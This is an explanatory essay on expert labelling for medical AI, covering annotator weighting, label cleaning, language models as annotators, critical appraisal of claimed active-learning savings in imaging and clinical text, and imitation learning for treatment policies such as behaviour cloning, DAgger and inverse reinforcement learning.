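A reader who can't tell what an image shows needs a way to say so. Krause and colleagues had graders judge image quality, and excluded 145 of the original 1,958 photographs because they were not fully gradable. Without this option, a reader has to guess, and nobody can later tell the guess from a considered answer. Suppose a radiologist is right 85% of the time overall, but on one image in five she guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. Those guesses account for two-thirds of her errors. If she may skip these images, the hospital should pass them to a more experienced colleague, because leaving them out would make the test set easier than real work.

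A simple vote also gives a trainee as much influence as a chest specialist. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to weight readers by accuracy even when nobody knows the correct answers. A program starts with the majority label for each image and counts how often each reader matches it. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to readers who matched more often, and uses those probabilities to re-estimate each reader's accuracy. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

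Suppose the program estimates that a specialist is right 95% of the time and that two trainees are each right 70% of the time. The specialist sees pneumonia in an X-ray and both trainees see none. If pneumonia was as likely as not beforehand, the odds of it are now (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² = 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 78%, whereas a majority vote would have labeled the X-ray as showing none.

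Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, use such weights to decide how many experts to ask. Their program asks two experts, calculates the probability that the combined label is right, and asks a third or fourth only while that probability is below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 95% and two experts who are each right 85% of the time agree, the program stops, because the probability is 97%. On three datasets, one of them artificial, the method needed up to 50% fewer answers than a version that did not adapt to the case, with comparable accuracy.

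Both methods estimate accuracy from agreement. If two readers mistake dust for a microaneurysm and a third does not, the program lowers its estimate of the third reader's accuracy. Mixing in a few images with known answers would help correct this.

### Relabelling suspect cases

A hospital with an archive of doubtful labels, such as those extracted from old reports, can have experts check the ones most likely to be wrong. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, train a model on the existing labels and rank the images by a score:

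score = −log₂ P(existing label) − entropy of the prediction

This version is for images with a single label. The first term is large when the model confidently predicts a different label. Subtracting the entropy moves ambiguous images down the list, because several experts might have to read them to reach a majority answer. Suppose three X-rays are labeled "no pneumonia" and the model gives them pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05. Their scores are 4.04, 0.35 and −0.21, so the X-ray at 0.95 goes to the radiologist first. Uncertainty sampling would have chosen the one at 0.60.

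The team tested the ranking on 26,684 chest X-rays whose labels came mostly from software that read the reports. Radiologists had later reviewed all the images, and 12.6% of the labels were wrong according to their answers. The researchers had introduced more than a third of these errors by flipping labels at random to raise the error rate. In a simulation of further readings, the ranking needed a third as many readings as random checking to reach a modest target of 90% correct labels, up from about 87%. The team left the entropy term out of this test because it made little difference with only two possible labels.

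Bernhardt and colleagues advise cleaning the test labels before the training labels. In an experiment with everyday photographs, 40% of the test labels were wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%, while one with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%. Anyone relying on these scores would have chosen the worse model. After the team relabelled 20% of the test images, the better model scored higher.

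Errors in training labels may do less damage than errors in test labels. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, an ordinary network's accuracy on the photographs fell from 73.6% to 64.1%, while the accuracy of a network pretrained on unlabelled images fell only from 80.7% to 78.7%. The hospital with 800 readings might therefore do well to use one reading per training case and save repeated readings for the test set.

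Relabelling works poorly when the errors are consistent, because the model learns them and then does not flag them. It is also harder when one image contains many labelled objects, a problem that *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) addresses for electron microscope images.

### Teaching the oracle

Experts can also get better at labelling as they work. Cha (2025), in *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, tested this at KAIST, a South Korean university, with 127 physicians who were not radiologists and averaged about three years of clinical experience. Of these, 62 sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and the other 65 had to tell pneumonia from oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs.

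Each physician worked through four rounds with a separate model. In every round, she first took a test and then looked at seven X-rays for 12 seconds each. Cha randomly assigned physicians to see these X-rays with correct labels or with no labels. The physician then labelled 30 new images by moving a slider to show how probable she thought each answer was, and the program retrained the model from scratch with her labels added.

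The table shows how far the physicians who saw correct labels, and their models, were ahead of the control group, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation).

| Task | Physicians, round 1 | Physicians, round 4 | Models, before any physician's labels | Models, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | −0.02 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Oedema or pneumonia | 0.07 | 1.01 | −0.04 | 1.02 |

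All four differences in round 4 were statistically significant, and they were large for less than a minute and a half of examples per round. The result for the models is less certain in the normal-or-abnormal task, because the models in the group with correct labels were already ahead, though not significantly, before any physician had labelled an image. The test set also had only 20 images, so a single image changed a score by five percentage points.

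Cha calls the result "knowledge augmentation", meaning that a person can learn from the model's training examples, generalise better than the model, and return more knowledge than she received. When Cha replaced the physicians with small neural networks, the networks learned from the examples but the main model did not improve meaningfully. Cha concludes that the improvement with physicians came from human learning.

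The results also fit a simpler explanation, that receiving correct labels made the physicians more accurate, and their more accurate labels made better models. The physicians could also connect the examples with years of medical training, which the small networks did not have.

The experiment also differed from a working active learning system. The program chose its questions at random, so the results do not show how well physicians would label the hard cases that a query strategy selects. The model had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers and took X-rays of 64 by 64 pixels as input, so better labels might help a modern pretrained network less. But the experiment is good evidence for the simple precaution of showing labellers a few examples with reliable answers before each batch.

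### Language models as annotators

A language model costs far less per label than a person. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared the two at labeling German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. Paid online workers cost about 8 cents per label and GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 of the model's labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human ones, at roughly a tenth of the cost. This advantage depended on asking the model the same two narrow questions as the workers, rather than one general question. Using active learning to choose which comments to label gave no reliable advantage over choosing them at random in this pool. People still labeled the test set.

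Medical labels need more specialised knowledge. In *Next Generation Active Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that labels from a single language model often fall short on specialised data. They combined five small models, using 50 correctly labelled examples to learn how much to rely on each, and came close to the results with human labels on four text collections. One collection consisted of abstracts of diabetes papers, but sorting abstracts is much easier than diagnosing patients. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review medical datasets in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* and conclude that researchers must retest the efficiency of language models in medicine before relying on it.

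Grading medical answers is one task with such a test. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. For *MeditronFO* (2026), researchers had an open model, Gemma-4-31B, decide whether answers met these criteria and compared its decisions with those of physicians. The model's agreement with individual physicians was 0.698 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves. The model could therefore be used in place of an additional physician on this task. But the physicians agreed with one another only moderately, so matching them is weak evidence that a decision is correct.

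### When the model is the better judge

OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers to HealthBench conversations and edit answers from its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve answers from the September 2024 models, and the answers they wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the physicians'. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because physicians don't normally write chat-style replies and GPT-4.1 did the scoring.

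Later results point the same way. In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test that concentrates on clinicians' own tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 in its basic version and 59.0 in a version for clinicians. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared answers from the free model GPT-5.5 Instant with answers by other physicians, and rated the model's higher on every criterion, including accuracy. OpenAI designed all of these tests and ran them on its own models. The tests also measure written advice, so they provide little evidence of skill at reading an X-ray or examining a patient.

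If a model is more accurate than the expert who checks it, the expert's corrections can make the labels worse. Suppose a model is right on 92% of cases and a physician on 85%, with independent errors. They disagree on 20.6% of cases, and the model is right in two-thirds of those. If the physician's answer always replaces the model's, accuracy falls from 92% to 85%. But when two physicians independently contradict the model, they are right about 74% of the time. A sensible rule for such a task is to have a second physician read the case before anyone changes the model's label.

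### Evidence beyond opinion

To find out which of the two is more accurate, a hospital needs a reference standard that does not depend on either. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer. A second X-ray some weeks later can show whether a shadow on the lung cleared, as an infection would, or kept growing. Krause and colleagues recommend checking for swelling at the centre of the retina with optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section, because their photographs showed only deposits that often accompany the swelling.

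These standards have gaps too. Physicians mostly biopsy patients they already suspect of having cancer, so a test set of biopsied patients leaves out cancers that nobody suspected. Pathologists also disagree about what a biopsy shows. Follow-up takes time, some patients never return, and treatment can change the outcome that would have revealed the diagnosis.

An adjudicated panel is usually the best standard available for questions that no further test can answer, such as the grade of retinopathy. Its members should record their opinions before they see the model's output. But if three radiologists read each of the hospital's 200 validation images, they use 600 of its 1,000 readings before any discussion begins. The hospital needs fewer readings if it uses the biopsy and follow-up results already in its records and convenes the panel only for the remaining images.

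## Measuring whether selection saves expert time

Published studies often report large savings from active learning. In *When uncertainty guides learning*, Akter, Al Farid and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort CT images of kidneys into normal, cyst, stone and tumour. They started with 200 labelled images and in each of six rounds added the 300 with the highest entropy. With 2,000 labels, the network reached an average test accuracy of 99.71%. The full training set had 8,716 images, so the researchers report a 77.1% reduction in labelling.

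The 77.1% saving compares active learning with labelling every image. When Akter and colleagues instead chose 2,000 images at random, accuracy was 99.37%, which was not statistically significantly different from the accuracy with active learning (p = 0.147). Random selection therefore saved as much labelling at almost the same accuracy, so most of the labels in this dataset were unnecessary under either method.

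A more useful comparison is between the number of labels that active learning and random selection need to reach the same accuracy. In *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop* (Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok, 2012), a classifier of handwritten digits needed 4,020 labels to reach 96% accuracy when images were chosen at random, but only 2,020 when active learning chose the images the classifier was least confident about.

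The kidney study has some evidence of this type from its early rounds. With 500 labels, average validation accuracy was 93.1% with entropy selection and about 55% with random selection. In one typical run, the first model recognised only 34.6% of the stones. Uncertainty sampling should then favour images with stones, and 227 of the next 300 images selected showed them.

The size of the gap is hard to trust, though. The same typical run reached 60.6% with only the 200 starting images, so adding 300 random ones would have made the model worse. The same type of network scored 98.45% when trained on all 8,716 labeled images, lower than with 2,000 random ones, so the training probably differed in other ways too. The researchers also count an average of 29 errors on 1,865 test images, which would mean 98.4% accuracy. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may be in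 both the training and test sets.

### What a simulation leaves out

In the kidney experiment, as in Lewis and Gale's study of news titles, researchers used existing labels instead of having an expert label examples during the experiment. This kind of retrospective simulation costs little, and researchers can repeat it with many strategies on the same data to find which labels help a model most. But it doesn't measure how long a radiologist would take to label the chosen images, how many she would get wrong or how long she would wait for the model to retrain. A simulation can also use information that a real project lacks. Akter and colleagues started with exactly 50 images from each of the four groups, which they could do only because they already knew the labels.

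Needing fewer labels does not necessarily save a proportional amount of expert time. Xu, Scheid and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating neurophysiologic data at scale with optimized human input*, report 83% less annotation time for finding epileptic seizures in recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain. The researchers simulated the selection on recordings that experts had already labelled. Their model needed about a sixth of the usual number of labels, and 1 − 1/6 is 83%, so the figure appears to assume that every recording takes equally long to label.

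Some of the improvement also came from pretraining on unlabelled recordings. The researchers measured it with the F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real seizures the model finds with the share of its detections that are right. With random selection, a network pretrained on everyday photographs scored 0.82 to 0.84, and one pretrained on brain recordings scored 0.89 to 0.91. The best query strategy raised this to 0.947 with 336 annotations. Pretraining added at least as much as case selection. Xu and colleagues recommend prospective studies, in which experts label the recordings as the program selects them.

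### The validation paradox

A hospital could use its own X-rays to test whether selection saves expert time, though the test could take more readings than selection would save. If the hospital has 800 readings for training, its radiologists could label 800 images chosen by entropy and another 800 drawn at random, and the team could compare the two models. This would take up to 1,600 readings, while selection could save only some of the original 800. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) describe this as the validation paradox: to find the best strategy for a task, a team has to use its labelling budget several times over, which defeats the purpose of active learning.

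Dividing the 800 readings into two groups of 400 is not much better. The hospital could still use all the labels by pooling them afterwards, but it would get its answer only after the budget was gone. With only one run of each strategy, the answer could also be due to chance.

Hospitals therefore have to rely on results from other people's data. Lüth and colleagues conclude that a strategy needs testing on many datasets and with several labeling budgets. They say the models in these tests should be trained as well as those a hospital would use, because better training also reduces the number of labels needed. They also recommend comparing the strategy with alternatives that need few resources, measuring the annotators' effort, and running a final test on datasets not used to develop the strategy.

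### Timing the annotators

The difference between counting labels and counting minutes is especially clear in text annotation, because sentences vary so much in length. Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok worked at MITRE, an American research organisation that was considering active learning for its annotation software. They simulated selecting 2,500 sentences for annotators to mark the names of people, places and organisations, using several measures of uncertainty and repeating each simulation 100 times. Active learning was well ahead of random selection when they counted sentences, but much of its lead disappeared when they counted words, because all but one of the measures favoured long sentences.

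They then timed eight colleagues who corrected a model's annotations, either in separate sentences or in whole documents. In the simulations, separate sentences had taught the model more per word, which suggested they would be more efficient. Measured by time, whole documents were slightly more efficient. Times varied widely, and sentences that slowed one person were often quick for another. This experiment did not compare active learning with random selection, but Clancy and colleagues found no published evidence that active learning reduced annotation time for this kind of task, and they left it out of the software.

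In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017) made the direct comparison using clinical notes. Their model had to find medical problems, treatments and tests. Their query strategy, CAUSE, groups similar sentences, ranks the groups by the model's average uncertainty, and takes the most uncertain sentence from each of the top groups. If an annotator marks the drug in one prescription, for example, the model should learn to find drugs in other prescriptions with the same format.

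In simulation, CAUSE did best. With about 7,200 words of training text, the model's F-measure was 0.713, compared with 0.696 for random selection and 0.697 for uncertainty sampling without groups. The researchers chose 7,200 words because they expected an annotator to get through about one word per second for two hours. Two nurses then did the work for two hours with each method:

| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, CAUSE | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, CAUSE |
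|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences annotated | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words in those sentences | 8,023 | 6,333 | 7,325 | 6,455 |
| Terms marked | 945 | 926 | 882 | 948 |
| Final F-measure | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

Random selection worked better for the first nurse and CAUSE for the second. Both nurses marked between seven and eight terms a minute with either method. The sentences CAUSE selected were more than twice as long as the random ones and contained almost three times as many terms, so each took about 30 seconds instead of 11. The simulation had assumed that every word takes the same amount of time, but the nurses read the sentences CAUSE selected more slowly, at 53 to 54 words a minute compared with 62 to 68. The first nurse got through 27% more words with random selection.

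With two nurses and one run of each method, differences of about 0.01 in F-measure could easily be due to chance. Both nurses also used random selection in the first week and CAUSE in the second, so practice may have improved the results for CAUSE. The second nurse marked 7% more terms in the second week, which may explain why CAUSE did better. The study shows that the lead in simulation was too small to rely on, not that active learning fails with real annotators.

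Chen and colleagues concluded that the query strategy should take annotation time into account. One way is to divide each sentence's uncertainty score by the number of seconds it will probably take to annotate. Suppose one sentence has a score of 0.9 and should take 30 seconds, while another has 0.5 and should take 11. The result is 0.045 per second for the quicker sentence and 0.030 for the slower one, so the nurse sees the quicker one first.

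This depends on good predictions of annotation time. According to Clancy and colleagues, Settles and others tried a similar approach in 2008, but it did not save time even though their predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual times on one dataset. *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text* (Chen, 2015) found versions with a model of annotation time more promising. *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested such a version, which cut annotation time by 20.5% to 30.2%. These savings are far smaller than 77% or 83%, but they are savings in people's working time.

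### A stronger random baseline

In 3D scans, a weak random baseline can also make active learning look better than it is. Most of a scan is background, meaning air or tissue that nobody needs to outline. Labelling a whole scan takes a lot of work, so Lüth and colleagues had each strategy select small blocks from scans. Blocks drawn at random contain mostly background. An expert can label them quickly, but the model learns little about the organs from them, so almost any strategy looks good in comparison.

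The researchers therefore tested foreground-aware random sampling. In the stronger of two versions, about a third of the blocks are chosen completely at random, a third are centred on a randomly chosen structure of interest, and a third are centred on the border of one. An annotator could find these structures by scrolling through a scan until, say, the left kidney appears, which usually takes much less effort than outlining it. But the simulation did not include the time for this search, which could be considerable for a small tumour.

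*nnActive* compares eight query methods, five based on uncertainty and three random. The researchers tested them on scans of 15 organs (AMOS), kidneys with tumours (KiTS), the heart (ACDC) and the hippocampus, a part of the brain. They used three budgets for each dataset, ranging from 100 to 300 blocks for the hippocampus and from 200 to 2,500 for AMOS and KiTS. They ran each experiment four times. Including additional tests, the study took more than 7,500 training runs.

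All five uncertainty-based methods did better than plain random sampling, but none reliably beat the stronger foreground-aware version, and only entropy won against it slightly more often than it lost. Foreground-aware sampling had the best average rank of the eight methods across all rounds. In the final round, however, it ranked above only plain random sampling, because the uncertainty-based methods improved as labels accumulated.

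The results also depended on the task. On AMOS, the uncertainty-based methods generally did worse than foreground-aware sampling at every budget. They kept selecting similar blocks, and the models sometimes completely missed small organs such as the adrenal glands. They did better on KiTS. Foreground-aware sampling provided too few examples of the different kinds of background there, so its models marked kidney or tumour where there was none. The uncertainty-based methods selected those areas. They also helped on the hippocampus scans but made little difference on the heart scans.

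Entropy also tended to select blocks full of structures, which take longer to outline than blocks of air. Lüth and colleagues had no annotators to time, so they measured how quickly a model's Dice score approaches that of a model trained on all the labels as the number of labelled foreground voxels grows. If one strategy halves the remaining gap with every 10,000 foreground voxels and another needs 20,000, the first is more efficient. Entropy was the least efficient overall by this measure, so it may have achieved its good Dice scores partly by giving the expert more work per block. The voxel count is only a rough guide to time, though, because a smooth liver is easier to outline than a ragged tumour of the same size.

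Smaller batches often improved the uncertainty-based methods, as did longer training. But halving the batch size doubles the number of times the team has to retrain the model and call the experts back.

### Balancing classes and adding noise

The same group then developed a strategy to correct the two main faults it had found, neglect of small structures and repetitive early batches. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) presents this strategy, class-stratified scheduled power predictive entropy (ClaSP PE), which changes entropy-based selection in two ways.

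The first change gives each structure its own ranking. For every location x in a scan and every structure c, the program multiplies the entropy by the predicted probability of that structure:

score for structure c = P(c|x) × entropy at x

The program then takes the same number of top blocks from each structure's list until these make up 66% of the batch, and selects the rest by ordinary entropy. In these lists, a block that may contain an adrenal gland is ranked only against other possible adrenal glands, not against uncertain areas of the liver. The program builds the lists from the model's predictions, so it needs no extra labels. But a list is of little use if the model can't yet recognise the structure at all.

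The second change adds random noise to the logarithm of each score, so that some blocks with lower scores get into the batch. The strength of the noise is 1/β, and β rises from 1 in the first selection round to 100 in the last:

β = 100^(t/T), where t is the current round and T the last one

Suppose two blocks have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the noise used here, the higher-scoring block ranks first with probability 0.8^β / (0.8^β + 0.4^β). This is 67% at the start, when β is 1, and 99.9% halfway through, when β is 10. Early batches are therefore varied, which should help with the cold start, and later batches follow the scores almost exactly. In the team's tests, constant noise used foreground labels more efficiently but lowered the Dice scores, and fading noise gave the best balance.

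Lüth and colleagues tested ClaSP PE in 24 settings, combining the four datasets from *nnActive* with three budgets and two block sizes. It had the highest average Dice score in the final round, 72.8 on a scale where a perfect match is 100, compared with about 62 for plain random sampling. It was also the only uncertainty-based method with a better average than foreground-aware sampling.

ClaSP PE still did significantly worse than the stronger foreground-aware version in roughly a fifth of comparisons, almost all on AMOS with few labels. AMOS has 15 organs, so 200 blocks divided equally give fewer than 14 per organ, compared with about 67 for each of the three structures in KiTS. Longer training helped on AMOS: ClaSP PE lost 60% of the comparisons and won none with 200 passes through the training data, but lost 32% and won 20% with 500 passes.

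The team had designed the method with these four datasets in mind, so they also tested it on four others without adjusting it for them. The table shows the Dice scores after the last round, and "foreground-aware" is the stronger version.

| Dataset | Plain random | Foreground-aware | Entropy | ClaSP PE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTS (liver and tumours) | 52.38 | 50.05 | 65.38 | 65.80 | 77.3 |
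| WORD (16 organs) | 78.03 | 78.25 | 78.96 | 78.42 | 80.7 |
| Tooth Fairy 2 (42 dental structures) | 64.32 | 68.61 | 71.97 | 71.49 | 72.6 |
| MAMA MIA (breast tumours) | 58.24 | 45.10 | 64.74 | 68.62 | 71.0 |

ClaSP PE never did significantly worse than either random method, and it did significantly better in more than half of the comparisons. Its advantage was largest on the two tumour datasets and negligible on WORD. Ordinary entropy had slightly higher final scores on WORD and Tooth Fairy 2. Foreground-aware sampling was not always the harder baseline to beat, since plain random sampling did better on both tumour datasets. The ClaSP PE results are the strongest for active learning in 3D scans, but they too come from simulations, and nobody knows how many hours of outlining the method would save.

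### A retinopathy project with two ophthalmologists

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the National Medical Center in Seoul to draw boxes around signs of diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Two ophthalmologists labeled the photographs between their other duties. They had time for eight rounds of 50, which increased the training set from 81 photographs to 481.

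The team compared four query strategies. The first picked the photographs with the lowest average confidence, and the second combined low confidence with disagreement between ten Monte Carlo dropout runs. The third, a hybrid, filled 70% of each batch with low-confidence photographs and the rest at random. The fourth picked all photographs at random. The scores below are mean average precision, averaged over three runs. A score of 1 means the model found every lesion without false alarms. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the expert's.

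| Labelled photographs | Random | Lowest confidence | Hybrid | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 131 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 231 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 331 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 431 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 481 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Random selection was clearly best in the first round, another example of the cold-start problem. With 431 photographs, the hybrid strategy was ahead, but its lead over random selection was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Kim and colleagues recommend starting with random selection, which is well supported, and switching later to a strategy based on uncertainty.

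The later comparison could hardly have shown a large difference, because by then each strategy had selected 350 of the 400 available photographs. Any two training sets differed by at most 50 photographs out of 431. In the last round, the pool was empty and all the strategies had the same training set. Even if the lead is real, the hybrid strategy reached the final score only one round early, which saved about 10% of the photographs. A pool of several thousand photographs would have been a better test.

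The team also tested whether labelling went faster when the model drew boxes for the ophthalmologists to correct. For each of 36 photographs, one ophthalmologist corrected the model's boxes and the other labelled from scratch. They swapped roles for part of the set so that the faster of the two would not always have the model's help. The boxes did not significantly change the average time (p = 0.52). The 95% confidence interval ran from 7.4 seconds faster with the boxes to 14.3 seconds slower, so a small effect in either direction is possible. The boxes seemed to speed up labelling for photographs with few lesions and slow it down for those with many, but these differences were not significant either.

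The ophthalmologists confirmed more lesions with the model's help (p = 0.0058). Most of the extra lesions were microaneurysms, which graders often miss. The labels may be better as a result, but the study had no independent standard to show whether the extra lesions were real. Even after the last round, only 55% of the model's boxes matched a lesion in the reference labels, so an ophthalmologist who trusted the boxes too much would have added errors. Kim and colleagues mention this risk and suggest measuring how often doctors confirm a false box.

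### Judging a claimed saving

A hospital that reads about a saving can check it in five steps:

1. Find the result for random selection with the same number of labels and the same training. If the authors compare their method only with labelling everything, the percentage says nothing about the query strategy. For 3D scans, look for both plain and foreground-aware random sampling.
2. Compare the results at several budgets, above all the one closest to the hospital's own. In Seoul, the best strategy at 131 photographs was the worst at 431.
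3. Check how many times the researchers repeated the experiment with different starting sets, and whether the lead is large compared with the variation between runs.
4. Convert labels into minutes. Suppose a strategy needs 240 sentences where random selection needs 480. At the nurses' speeds, the 240 selected sentences take 120 minutes and the 480 random ones take 88. Half as many labels would then cost 36% more time.
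5. Look for a trial with real annotators, preferably more than two, who use both methods in random order. The time should include searching for structures, correcting the model's suggestions and waiting for it to retrain.

Few studies will pass all five, but the hospital can do part of the fourth step itself without running into the validation paradox. In one early round, it can mix 50 selected X-rays with 50 random ones, hide from the radiologists which are which, and time each reading. All 100 labels remain useful for training. If the selected X-rays take 1.5 times as long, the strategy saves time only if it needs less than two-thirds as many labels as random selection. The nurses took about 2.8 times as long on selected sentences, so selection would have saved them time only if it needed less than about 36% as many labels.

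## Turning expert demonstrations into a policy

A model usually has to learn treatment decisions from demonstrations instead of labels. Suppose an anaesthetist sets a patient's fluid and vasopressor doses every 15 minutes during a five-hour operation. The record of that operation is a demonstration with 20 decisions. With a few hundred such records, a team can either train a model to copy the doses or infer what the anaesthetist was trying to achieve and then search for a policy that achieves it.

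Copying physicians' actions is simpler than inferring the reward behind them, but a copied policy covers only the drugs and situations in the records. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a compact statement of preferences that another agent can use, even in a slightly different setting. If the hospital starts using a new vasopressor, the copied policy has no doses for it. With an inferred reward that weighs blood pressure against fluid, the team can still compare doses of the new drug, provided they know how patients respond to it.

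*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) uses "imitation learning" for replicating an expert's behaviour and "apprenticeship learning" for trying to match or surpass the expert's results. Many other authors use the two terms interchangeably.

### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning turns the records into an ordinary supervised learning problem. The team splits every operation into pairs of a patient's state and the dose that followed, then trains a classifier to predict the dose from the state, as it would train one to predict pneumonia from an X-ray. The policy chooses the dose with the highest predicted probability. A common measure of training error is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the recorded dose. The loss is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 1.61 when p = 0.2.

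The state has to include whatever the expert based her decision on, which may include earlier events. Pace and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients whose physician treats anyone with a positive result in any of the last three tests. Two patients with a negative test today may therefore receive different treatment, and a model that receives only today's test can't distinguish them. The *POETREE* policy is a decision tree that passes a summary of the patient's history from each step to the next.

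### How errors compound

A cloned policy may encounter patient states unlike those it trained on, because its own doses help determine which states come next. This is less of a problem for an X-ray classifier, which usually works on images like those in its training data. If the policy gives too much vasopressor, the patient's blood pressure may rise to a level the anaesthetist would never have allowed. The records then contain no example of what to do, so another error becomes more likely.

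*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage. Suppose each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy's action differs from the expert's in a share ε of the states that the expert reaches. Over T steps, the policy's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With a 2% error rate per step and 20 steps, the bound is 20² × 0.02 = 8, equivalent to the maximum loss on eight of the 20 steps. If each error affected only its own step, the added loss would be at most Tε = 0.4.

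The worst case is when all the errors fall on the first dose. An average error rate of 2% over 20 steps allows a rate of 40% at the first step and zero after that. If every patient who gets a wrong first dose then has 20 bad intervals, the expected number of bad intervals per patient is 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the errors are spread evenly and no patient recovers from one, the expected number is about 3.7.

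*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that if the team trains with the log loss, the number of demonstrations it needs for a given total shortfall from the expert's performance can grow in proportion to the length of the treatment. The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the model can represent her policy exactly, and that it uses the same parameters at every step. Under these assumptions, ten-hour operations would need twice as many demonstrations as five-hour ones, whereas the older analysis implied four times as many. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and a video game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall once the researchers had put the rewards on a common scale.

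Physicians don't fit these assumptions well. Two anaesthetists may choose different doses for the same patient. When experts vary like this, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Records also leave out things the anaesthetist saw or heard, so a model trained on them can't represent her policy exactly.

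### Asking about the states the learner reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the missing examples in a loop:

1. The team trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. The policy acts, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of those states.
4. The team adds her answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

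In early rounds, the expert can take over for some steps so that the first, poor policies don't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach. After the last round, the team keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The benefit depends on whether the expert could still recover from an error. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the final policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the states it reaches itself, its added cost is at most uTε. With u = 2 and, as before, T = 20 and ε = 0.02, this bound is 2 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.8. If nobody can recover from a wrong dose, u may be as high as 20, and the bound returns to 8.

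Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. With behaviour cloning, the number of falls did not drop as a person demonstrated more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, had always jumped well before reaching them.

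DAgger combines apprenticeship learning with active learning, since the learner's behaviour determines which states the expert labels, but in its basic form the expert has to label all of them. Hussein, Elyan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep imitation learning for 3D navigation tasks*, selected states according to the policy's confidence, as in uncertainty sampling. A small number of these extra labels significantly improved policies for navigating simulated 3D spaces. The labels came from a program that already knew the best route, so they were always correct and required no human time.

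A hospital can't simply run this loop on patients, because finding out which states a half-trained policy reaches would mean letting it treat people. Pace and colleagues call such experiments unethical and impractical. The hospital could have the model suggest doses while the anaesthetist continues to decide, and record where the two differ, but the patients would then stay in the states that her doses lead to, which the records already cover. A simulator would avoid the danger, but it would have to be realistic about states that few patients have ever been in, where the hospital has the least data.

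### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same records to infer the reward behind them. Suppose an anaesthetist gives a vasopressor whenever blood pressure falls below 65 and otherwise gives nothing. She may be maximising the time at target pressure, protecting the kidneys, or just following the hospital's protocol. All three explanations fit every dose in the record, but they could lead to different decisions for a patient whose kidneys have already failed.

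Even stranger explanations are mathematically possible. Doubling a reward never changes which policy is best. In lecture slides on the method, Martin gives the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They proposed choosing the one that gives the expert's policy the largest margin over the alternatives. Suppose the expert's dose has a long-term value of 5.0 under each of two candidate rewards, while the next best dose has a value of 4.9 under the first and 3.0 under the second. This method selects the second reward because its margin is 2.0 rather than 0.1. The method also requires a limit on the size of the reward, because multiplying every value by ten would multiply the margin by ten.

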